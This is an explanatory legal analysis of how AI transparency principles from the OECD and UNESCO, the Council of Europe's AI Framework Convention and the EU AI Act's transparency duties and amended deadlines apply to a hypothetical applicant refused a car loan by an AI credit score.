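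In *The United States Withdraws* (Bruce, 2025), the State Department's spokesperson objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine. She did not mention AI. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general at the time, said she deeply regretted the decision to withdraw (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from educational and cultural agency*, 2025).

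The withdrawal changes little for the AI principles. The United States was not a member during the year in which governments had to submit the Recommendation to their authorities, and from January it will no longer have to report on it. American companies had no duties under the Recommendation. The United States remains an OECD member and an adherent to the OECD principles.

It does show that peer pressure is fragile, because a government that dislikes the scrutiny can leave. In September 2026 the United States also gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before (Lee, 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*).

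### How non-binding principles gain legal effect

The most direct way for these texts to become binding is for a legislature to copy them into law. The OECD counts the EU, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States among those that have used its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle in laws and regulations. A copied definition has the force of domestic law and does not change when the OECD revises its own. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 uses the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". In 2023 the OECD revised its definition so that objectives could be explicit or implicit, but this did not amend the US statute. Anyone applying a copied definition therefore needs the wording in the statute, which may differ from the current OECD text.

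Contracts can also make such requirements binding. If the bank's contract requires the software firm to disclose the system's known limitations, the bank can sue when the firm refuses. A clause that only requires the system to "comply with the OECD AI Principles" is much weaker, because a judge would have to decide what was "feasible and useful". Public bodies can set similar requirements in their tenders, for instance by accepting only systems that keep usable logs. The rights under these contracts normally belong to the buyer, so the refused applicant could not rely on them.

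Courts can also use soft law to interpret rights that are already binding. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade unions, the European Court of Human Rights took account of international texts that did not bind Turkey when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights. A judge deciding whether someone received a fair account of an automated decision could use paragraph 38 of UNESCO's Recommendation in a similar way. This works only where a binding right exists, and the judge may give the text little weight.

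EU lawyers take the legal effects of non-binding texts seriously. On 4 March 2026 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1*, on equality and artificial intelligence. In a statement on the EU's position, Bulgaria noted that the text would not bind the Council of Europe's members but could "produce legal effects" for the EU. This probably reflects a 2014 judgment on wine standards, in which the Court of Justice held that non-binding recommendations can have legal effects if they can decisively influence EU legislation. Bulgaria also recorded how it would interpret the text's terms on gender, which suggests it thought the text could have consequences.

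Finally, a company can expose itself to liability by claiming to follow a principle. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can mislead consumers by announcing that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. Other false claims about a service can be misleading too. If the bank's website promised that every refused applicant could put her case to an officer with the power to reverse the decision, a consumer authority could compare that promise with the helpline. "We are committed to trustworthy AI" would probably be too vague to test. (Courts may also treat voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done.)

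Few companies make claims that would expose them to legal risk. *Responsible AI in practice*, by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, gathered information on about 3,000 companies and found that only one in ten had publicly committed to an AI governance framework.

### Have the principles become customary law?

Customary international law binds states without a treaty. A customary rule exists only when states generally and consistently follow a practice and believe that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Practice alone is not enough, because states do many things consistently out of courtesy or convenience, such as greeting visiting presidents with a red carpet.

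Almost every government has endorsed at least one of the AI texts, which raises the question of whether the principles have become customary international law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can provide evidence of *opinio juris*, depending on their content and how states adopted them. Resolution 78/265 passed without a vote, and Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Releases New Guide to Help Lawmakers Worldwide, Navigate AI Regulation* describes the adoption of the UNESCO Recommendation as unanimous. It would also be hard to find a government that openly defends secret and unchallengeable decisions by machines.

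But the argument fails, mainly because governments do not believe the principles bind them. UNESCO's members agreed to apply their text voluntarily, and the G20's leaders called theirs non-binding, so their endorsements are poor evidence that they thought the texts were compulsory. During the UNESCO negotiations, a large majority cited the text's non-binding status as a reason to reject weaker wording on open data. So many governments may have accepted the principles because they did not think they were creating law.

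State practice is also limited. The UNESCO guide that Media Rights Agenda covers lists France, South Korea and the EU as having transparency obligations for AI, but many other governments have endorsed the principles without passing comparable laws. The existing laws are weak evidence of custom unless states passed them because they thought international law required it. The EU acted mainly to regulate its own market and protect people in it.

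Some of the content is already binding because it repeats human rights law. For example, a defendant convicted on the basis of a risk score he cannot see or contest may have a fair-trial claim, with or without the UNESCO Recommendation. But this overlap does not create a duty under customary international law to name a staff member who can review a loan refusal. Even if such a duty existed, it would bind the state, and the loan applicant would normally still need a domestic law to use against the bank.

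The case for a rule of customary international law would become much stronger if many more states enacted similar duties and began accusing states without them of breaking international law.

### Does soft law lead to binding law or replace it?

Supporters of soft law can point out that governments agreed on the OECD Recommendation in 2019, when a treaty would have taken years longer and might have attracted fewer of them. The Recommendation also gave legislators a shared vocabulary. The European Parliament (2020) cited it in a report that asked the European Commission to propose binding rules on AI, and the EU adopted its AI Act four years later. By its own count, UNESCO helped 60 member states in 2024 to bring the principles of its separate Recommendation into national laws and policies, but that figure does not show how many of them passed a law.

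At the UN, soft law has led to new institutions. After resolution 78/265, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and resolution 79/325, on a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, in August 2025. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. The panel can give governments better evidence for legislation but cannot require them to legislate.

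Critics worry that endorsing principles lets governments and companies look responsible with little effort, which reduces the pressure for enforceable rules. The survey by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation supports part of this. It found that 44% of the companies reported having an AI strategy, but far fewer had publicly committed to any framework for governing AI. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* adds that 31% claimed to have AI training programmes but only 12% offered structured, comprehensive training, and that disclosure about training data and users' rights was uneven. Some companies may have good rules that they do not publish. Still, these are poor results for texts that rely on voluntary action, years after the OECD and UNESCO adopted their principles.

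Nobody knows which governments would have legislated sooner without soft law, so the survey does not show that soft law delayed them. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which were also non-binding, offer a better comparison. The EU adopted a binding data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it with a stricter regulation, the GDPR, in 2016. The United States had endorsed the same guidelines but passed no general federal privacy law in the following four decades.

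The same kind of text thus preceded strong law in one place and none in another, which suggests that soft law influences the content of laws governments already want more than it persuades governments to legislate. If so, a government's endorsement of the AI principles is a poor guide to whether someone refused a loan there can demand reasons.

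## The Council of Europe treaty and when it will bind

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS 225) does better on the five-step test than the recommendations and resolutions. It is a treaty that states accept by ratifying, and its text uses "shall" almost throughout (Council of Europe, 2024). But its duties fall on states, it gives no court power to enforce them, and by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The treaty is not in force and cannot enter into force before 2027.

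We can first consider what the treaty would change for the woman refused a car loan if it were in force and her country had chosen to apply it to private companies, including her bank.

### Article 8: transparency and oversight

Article 8 is a single sentence, and the detail is in the explanatory report. Each party must "adopt or maintain measures" to ensure adequate requirements on transparency and oversight, tailored to the context and the risks. These include requirements for identifying AI-generated content.

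In that report, the Council of Europe suggests recording the origin of the data, the training methods and the steps taken to reduce risks. People affected by an important decision should learn how far a machine made it and what the risks are. The bank told the applicant in its letter that it had used an AI system. On this reading, it should probably also have told her that it normally refuses anyone who scores below 60.

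Because the drafters treat transparency as "a question of degree", a breach is hard to prove. One country might require banks to tell each refused applicant why she was refused, while another might require only a general list of the factors banks consider. Both could claim to comply, though a country with no requirements could not.

The drafters use "oversight" broadly, to include ethical guidelines, codes of practice, public consultations and awareness programmes. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers in some cases. The report only "encourages" parties to provide for human oversight under this article, so a government might claim to comply without requiring any human oversight. The best reply is that the other measures alone are not "adequate" for decisions with serious consequences.

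### Article 14: enough information to contest a decision

Article 14 matters most to the applicant. It requires parties to make accessible and effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI, though only where their existing international obligations already require a remedy. To support those remedies, parties need three kinds of measure:

1. Organisations must document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and about their use. They must give it to the bodies authorised to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected.
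2. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". Where relevant and appropriate, it must also let them contest the use of the system itself.
3. The people concerned must have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

The bank's letter would fail on the second point, as it failed the OECD principle, because it omits the missed payments. A government might argue that it was not "appropriate" to give her that information, but requiring information to be sufficient for her would make little sense if she never received it. The third point goes further than the OECD principle because she can complain to an authority outside the bank, rather than to a designated member of staff as UNESCO recommends. A public interest organisation may also be able to complain where national law allows.

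Her case would first have to meet two conditions: the system must be capable of significantly affecting human rights, and it must have at least substantially informed the decision. The drafters leave both largely to each party. The first condition is easier for her to meet because the drafters list creditworthiness decisions among the uses whose harmful effects could become human rights violations, and because her case involves false personal data. She should meet the second easily, since the loan officer confirmed the score without opening her file. Her case would be weaker if the officer had worked through the whole file and treated the score as a minor factor.

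Parties may also restrict the information for reasons such as public order or security, as far as human rights law permits.

### Article 15: safeguards and notice

Article 15(1) preserves existing procedural rights but does not create new ones. When an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, the state must ensure that they have effective procedural guarantees under the law that already applies. For example, if national law gives people a hearing before they lose a benefit, the authority cannot drop the hearing because software now makes the calculation.

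Human oversight gets firmer treatment here than under Article 8. The drafters give human review, before or after the decision, as an example of an effective guarantee. Where appropriate, the reviewers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. The loan officer has the authority, but a review done without reading the file is probably not effective.

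Article 15(2), on notice, has softer wording. Parties "shall seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know they are interacting with an AI system and not a human. The drafters meant this for direct interaction, such as with a chatbot on a government website. They do not expect a notice where the use of AI is obvious, or where a notice would defeat the purpose of the system, as in some police work. The loan applicant filled in an ordinary web form, so this paragraph probably does not help her, and she would have to rely on Articles 8 and 14.

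### Article 26: someone to check compliance

Each party must set up or designate at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty. It must work independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. This requirement is narrower than "oversight" in Article 8, which could include an awareness campaign. A campaign would not qualify as a compliance mechanism because it has no power to investigate.

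A party can give the job of supervision to its data protection authority, its equality body or several authorities together, instead of creating a new AI regulator. The drafters also accept a unit inside a government body, provided it is sufficiently independent of the relevant people in government and parliament. These bodies supervise the treaty as each party has put it into effect, so even a well-funded regulator would have little to enforce if the national rules were weak.

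### How much choice governments keep

Because the duties bind states, the applicant could not normally sue the bank for breaching Article 14.

The words "adopt or maintain" allow governments to rely on existing laws. But the treaty usually follows them with "ensure", which requires the measures to achieve a result, whether they are new or old. A government whose current laws leave people unable to contest automated decisions cannot meet Article 14 by maintaining them. However, the government makes the first assessment of its own laws.

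Federal states can also limit their obligations through a reservation under Article 33, the only one the treaty allows. It lets them accept obligations in line with their division of powers, as long as the treaty applies to the central government. On matters that belong to the constituent states, the federal government then only has to inform those states of the provisions and encourage them to act.

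### The choice over private companies

Parties have to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. If the government had hired the bank to run a subsidised loan scheme, the treaty would cover the scoring for that scheme.

An ordinary car loan comes under Article 3(1)(b), which requires parties to "address risks and impacts" from other private companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each party can either apply Chapters II to VI, which include Articles 8, 14 and 15, or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

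The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway chose to apply the chapters when it signed in 2024. The EU did the same when it ratified, for companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. It said it would do this through the AI Act and that other EU law may contribute.

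Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration does not name a law, a regulator or a date, so an applicant in Ukraine cannot use it to find out what her bank must do, as an applicant in the EU can with the AI Act. According to the explanatory report, even voluntary measures can be enough under Article 3(1)(b), so a code of conduct for Ukrainian banks might satisfy the article if the code addressed the risks. The declaration also excludes Russian-occupied territory for as long as the occupation lasts.

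Ukraine can still change its choice. It has not ratified the treaty, and parties may amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expect countries that take this route to develop their approach as they regulate the private sector. A country may not use "other measures" to reduce its existing human rights obligations.

The database shows no declaration from any other signatory. Britain, Japan and the United States can wait until they ratify to say how they would treat their companies.

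Under the EU's founding treaties, an international agreement that the EU concludes binds all 27 member states, so this treaty would bind them even though none has signed it individually. Such agreements also rank above ordinary EU legislation, so once the treaty is in force, the Court of Justice should interpret the AI Act consistently with Article 14 where the wording allows. The Court is much less likely to strike down an EU law for breaching the treaty, because words such as "adequate" leave legislators so much discretion.

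### Security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. The treaty covers ordinary policing, such as the use of facial recognition to find burglars, but it may not cover the same software when an intelligence agency uses it to find foreign spies. National security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions.

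The treaty does not cover national defence, though other international law still applies. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would probably not apply if the software firm tested its scoring model on old, anonymised files, but it probably would if the firm let the trial version decide real applications.

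These exclusions don't affect the car loan, but they matter a great deal for surveillance, where people rarely know that a system has flagged them and are least able to demand an explanation.

### Reports instead of a court

Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, which consists of government representatives, within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that. The Conference's recommendations are not binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The treaty sets no fixed schedule for the Conference's meetings.

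If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means. They can agree to go to an international court, but neither can force the other to. The treaty gives the loan applicant no way to bring a complaint to the Conference. In a Council of Europe country, she might be able to take the state to the European Court of Human Rights, but only for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights. The court could use the AI treaty at most to help interpret the Convention. A party can leave the treaty on a little over three months' notice.

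### Is the treaty in force?

A three-month waiting period begins once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified the treaty. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends. Some countries use acceptance or approval instead of ratification, with the same effect.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). This counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Four more are needed, including three from member states. Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Japan would be enough, but Norway, Canada, Japan and the United States would not, because only Norway is a member.

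Suppose the last of the four ratifies in the coming weeks:

| Date of the fifth ratification | Three months end | Treaty enters into force |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | 10 March 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| 31 December 2026 | 31 March 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 May 2027 |

In the first two cases, the first national reports would be due by 1 April 2029. The treaty would bind only the five that had ratified, and each country that ratified later would wait three months before being bound.

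Other countries may have ratified since 23 October 2026, the date of the Dutch Treaty Database's figures, but that would have been too late to bring the treaty into force by early December, which required a fifth ratification by 31 August. The database usually records a signature or ratification within about a month, according to its log of changes, so four ratifications from the summer would have appeared by late October.

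Some pages wrongly give a date for the treaty's entry into force. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gives 1 November 2025, after ratification by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. France has not signed the treaty, and the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified it. Entry into force on that date would also have required a fifth ratification in July 2025, but the Dutch log has no entry between Ukraine's signature that May and Uruguay's in September.

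In a January 2025 note on who can join the treaty, the Council of Europe (2025) marked it "not yet entered into force". The Council of Europe Treaty Office's chart of signatures and ratifications is the source to check for later changes, since the organisation's Secretary General receives the ratifications.

Signing has a modest legal effect before ratification. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. This might rule out a deliberate attempt to make the treaty unworkable, but it doesn't require anyone to explain a loan refusal, for example.

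### Is it too weak?

DailyAI's *First international treaty signed to align AI with human rights* (2024) pointed out that the treaty, although described as legally enforceable, seems to have no specific sanctions such as fines and relies mainly on monitoring. This is correct, but few human rights treaties impose fines, and a party can put fines in its own law, as the EU has done. The treaty's wording is a more serious weakness. A government can decide that a system does not "significantly" affect human rights, choose voluntary measures for its companies, and then report on its own performance to a conference of other governments.

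The drafters say they kept the principles general so that countries with different legal systems could apply them flexibly as the technology changed. They also wanted as many states as possible to join, an aim they mention when explaining the reservation for federal states. The same reasoning fits the choice over private companies. A stricter treaty that the United States and Japan refused to sign might protect fewer people.

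The treaty's breadth has attracted signatures. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. Only five of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it have done so: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. When the treaty opened for signature, the Council of Europe's secretary general hoped for "quick ratifications". The first came 20 months later from the EU, which already had its AI Act.

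There is a good case for the general wording of Article 8, which has to work for hospitals, banks and chatbots in very different legal systems. The treaty's approach to private companies is harder to defend, because they make many of the decisions that people most want explained, such as those on loans and jobs. It is also harder to accept because the treaty is difficult to tighten later. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, and the drafters expected major changes to come through separate protocols, which would need their own ratifications.

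## Transparency duties and deadlines in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not the Council of Europe treaty enters into force, and it turns much of what the OECD and UNESCO recommend on transparency into duties backed by fines. Some of these duties already apply. Those on credit scoring and other high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them just days before that date.

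The European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act that shows the changes.

### Five questions that determine the duties

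The Act covers a system only if it infers how to produce its outputs. This includes a bank's machine-learning score but not a scorecard whose points the bank's staff chose by hand. The Act also excludes systems built solely for scientific research and those used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to Article 50.

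The software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A freelancer who regularly earns money from AI-generated videos is also a deployer, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A company can become a provider by rebranding a system, substantially modifying it or changing its purpose. For example, if the bank used a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants, it would take on the provider's duties because this is a new, high-risk purpose. The chatbot's developer would then have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

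An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and essential services, including credit scoring. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Omnibus narrowed this second group. Features that only add convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

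A provider can treat a listed use as low-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only sorts incoming forms. The provider must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. This exception never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate things such as a person's finances or behaviour. Credit scoring is profiling, so the software firm cannot avoid the high-risk rules by pointing out that a loan officer makes the final decision.

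Article 50 applies to systems that interact with people or generate content, whether or not they are high-risk. The Commission considers a system interactive only if it holds a genuine two-way exchange with a person. The loan applicant's web form only collected data, so Article 50 does not cover it, but the article would cover a chatbot on the bank's website.

Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, as large language models do, have separate duties under Article 53. The software firm trained its scoring model only on loan data, so the model is not general-purpose and Article 53 does not apply.

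For the car loan, the relevant duties are therefore in Articles 13 and 26.

### Article 13: instructions for the deployer

The software firm must design its system so that the bank can interpret the output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions for use, which have to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover at least:

- who the provider is and what the system is for
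- the accuracy the provider found in testing, and known circumstances that could reduce it
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- the measures for human oversight
- the computing resources and maintenance the system needs, and its expected lifetime.

Where relevant, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups, what input data it needs, how to read its logs, what changes the provider has already planned, and any features that help explain its outputs.

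With good instructions for the scoring system, the bank would know what a score of 52 implies about the chance of default. It would also know that the score is less reliable for people with short credit histories and that mistakes in credit bureau data can lower it. Those two limitations would have given the loan officer reasons to open the applicant's file.

The requirement on explanations is fairly weak, because the firm has to describe explanatory features only "where applicable", and a system might not have any. But a score with no sign of what produced it is hard to interpret, so a firm that supplied only that might breach the general design duty. Article 13 does not require anyone to understand how the model works internally.

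The instructions for use are written for the bank, but the applicant may be able to read them too. Providers must register most listed high-risk systems in the EU database, and under Annex VIII the entry includes the instructions in electronic form. These instructions come close to the general information on capabilities and limitations that the OECD asks for.

### Article 26: notices to workers and people affected by decisions

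An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. If the bank wanted to rank its call-centre staff with AI, for example, it would have to tell them first.

Article 26(11) protects people outside the organisation. A deployer that uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using the system. The duty therefore applies even when a loan officer is involved in the decision.

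A notice as short as "We use an AI system to assess loan applications" would probably satisfy Article 26(11). The article does not specify when the person must receive it, so a bank might argue that it can wait until the refusal letter. Putting the notice on the application form would be safer and more useful. Under the preamble to the 2024 Act, the notice should also cover the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation under Article 86. A preamble does not create duties on its own, but regulators and courts use it to interpret the articles. The bank told the applicant in its letter that it had used an AI system but did not mention her right to an explanation, so the letter meets the wording of Article 26(11) but falls short of the preamble.

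This duty covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so Article 26(11) does not require a hospital to notify a patient when an AI-based medical device analyses her scan, even if the device is high-risk.

Under Article 27, deployers that use an AI system to score people's creditworthiness must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it and send the results to the regulator. The Act does not require them to show the assessment to applicants.

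As of early December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to the bank, so the AI Act does not require it to tell a loan applicant that software scored her. The bank's letter was poor, but it did more than the Act currently requires. Data protection law may already require more.

### Article 50: disclosure, marking and labels

| Situation | Who must act | What they must provide | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
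| A person interacts directly with an AI system | Provider | Notice that it is AI | The use of AI is obvious |
| A system generates audio, images, video or text | Provider | A machine-readable mark that makes the output detectable | Standard editing and minor changes |
| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Notice that the system is operating | Lawful use against crime |
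| Someone publishes a deepfake | Deployer | A label people can see or hear | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work |
| Someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | A label | Human review or editorial control, with someone holding editorial responsibility |

People must get this information clearly, and no later than when they first interact with the system or encounter the content. The Commission interprets the exception for obvious AI narrowly and the definition of a deepfake broadly. The person, place or event shown need not be real if it plausibly could be, so a realistic video of an invented politician may need a label. The person publishing the video cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, because viewers would need special software to detect the mark.

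Someone who reviews AI-generated text must know the subject and examine the text's substance, not just its spelling. An editor who approved an article the way the loan officer approved the refusal would not qualify for the exception.

The Act leaves a large gap because it does not require private individuals to label deepfakes they make for fun and post on social media, although other laws may apply. The provider of the software must still mark the output.

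Marks must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The OECD principles have a similar qualifier, but under the AI Act a regulator can dispute a company's claim that something was not feasible. The Commission's guidelines also exempt source code, very short outputs and content that only machines will process.

The guidelines are not binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes, and their formal status is slightly unclear. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions were ready. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted. When last updated on 5 November, however, the page offered them in all 24 official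 EU languages except Romanian and gave no adoption date after 20 July. The uncertainty matters little because Article 50 itself has applied since 2 August.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the rules on marking and labelling. The code does not cover chatbot notices or emotion recognition. It generally requires several layers of machine-readable marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Several layers help because each can fail in a different way. For instance, a screenshot removes the information stored in an image file, but a watermark hidden in the pixels may survive.

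The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. The Commission also promises signatories "legal certainty", which somewhat overstates the code's effect. In the Omnibus, the EU's legislators describe such codes as having limited legal effect and creating no presumption of compliance. A company that signs can explain more easily how it complies, but a regulator could still find that its marks do not work. Companies that do not sign must show by other adequate means that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

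Law firms have mixed views of the guidelines. Reed Smith complains in *Always read the label* that the guidelines do not answer the questions that matter most in practice. The complaint is fair for the obvious-AI exception, which requires a provider to judge what a reasonably observant person would notice. A provider can avoid that judgment by always disclosing the use of AI.

### Article 53: documentation for general-purpose models

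The developer of a general-purpose AI model must prepare:

- technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, for regulators that request it
- information for companies that build the model into their own systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content used to train the model, based on an official template.

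Only the summary has to be public. If the bank's chatbot ran on another company's language model, the chatbot's provider would receive the second item, but the bank's customers could read only the summary. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two items if they publish the weights and information on architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category.

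A separate code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for the documentation. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available.

### What model developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, measures how much the main developers tell the public. In the third edition, published in December 2025, Alexander Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how each company built its flagship model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release. A company earned a point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. Companies could submit their own information, and the researchers searched public documents for those that did not.

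IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the team had changed many of the indicators and some of the companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has.

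These scores measure what companies publish, so they are weak evidence of whether they comply with Article 53. The French developer Mistral signed the EU's code for general-purpose models and still scored only 18. That score may be compatible with following the code, because most of the documentation it requires goes to regulators and business customers. The scores are also a year old and predate the Commission's power to fine model developers. But they suggest that most large developers could publish much more, since IBM scored 95.

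### The fines

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Articles 13, 26 and 50 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 53 | €15 million or 3%, imposed by the Commission for intentional or negligent breaches |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two figures. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower one in national proceedings. Except for fines over prohibited practices, the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are companies with fewer than 750 staff that are too large to count as small or medium-sized.

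If the bank has an annual turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million for not notifying applicants once Article 26 applies. A small software firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000 for poor instructions. Actual fines should usually be much lower, because authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

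Article 99(4), which sets the €15 million tier of fines, does not list the rights assessment under Article 27. Member states must still set penalties for breaches of Article 27, but these may vary between countries.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, many systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

### What applies when

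| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53, for models placed on the market from that date |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, and the Commission's power to fine model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
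| 2 August 2027 | Article 53, for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 and 26 and the other main high-risk duties, for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The main high-risk duties, for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk duties, for older systems intended for public authorities |

Pages written before July 2026 often give the old date of 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses. Some give 2 February 2027 as the deadline for older generative systems to mark their output, which is the date the Commission originally proposed. The final regulation shortened that grace period by two months, to 2 December 2026.

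The duty to register high-risk systems, in Article 49, was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules on which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so providers probably have nothing to register.

### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system that is on the market before its date in the table is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers. If the software firm's system does not change, the bank may never have to notify applicants under Article 26(11).

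The exemption covers all units of the same type and model of system. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, once a provider has lawfully placed one unit on the market, it can keep selling others of the same design without additional obligations. A firm could therefore release a scoring system in November 2027 and sell it to new banks for years without writing Article 13 instructions. The exemption ends in 2030 for public authorities' systems but has no end date for those that private banks use.

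Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The preamble to the 2024 Act equates it with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in its original compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This is hard to apply to an older system that never had such an assessment. A new colour scheme would not count, while extending the score from car loans to mortgages might. Retraining the model on recent data is the hardest case, and it matters because lenders need to update their models as the economy changes. The Act does not settle whether retraining is significant, but a regulator could reasonably treat it that way if it noticeably changed who gets a loan.

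The rules for generative AI are stricter. Older systems had only until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and the other duties in Article 50 had no grace period. Nobody has to label content generated before 2 August 2026, although the Commission encourages it.

### Why late standards led to the delay

The Act sets many requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure or method of measurement. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details.

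In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so only in October 2025. In July 2026 the EU's legislators still cited the delay in the standards as a reason to change the dates, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

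The lack of standards matters especially for systems such as credit scoring, because providers of most listed systems assess their own compliance and no outside body confirms that they have done enough. Following a draft standard does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council made those deadlines fixed start dates, so the duties will apply even if some standards are still missing.

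### Was it right to postpone?

There is a good practical case for the delay. Without standards, the software firm might have spent heavily on tests that it later had to repeat, and some countries would have had no authority it could ask for advice. Authorities might also have interpreted the same words differently, so a system could have been lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to deal with this uncertainty than small ones.

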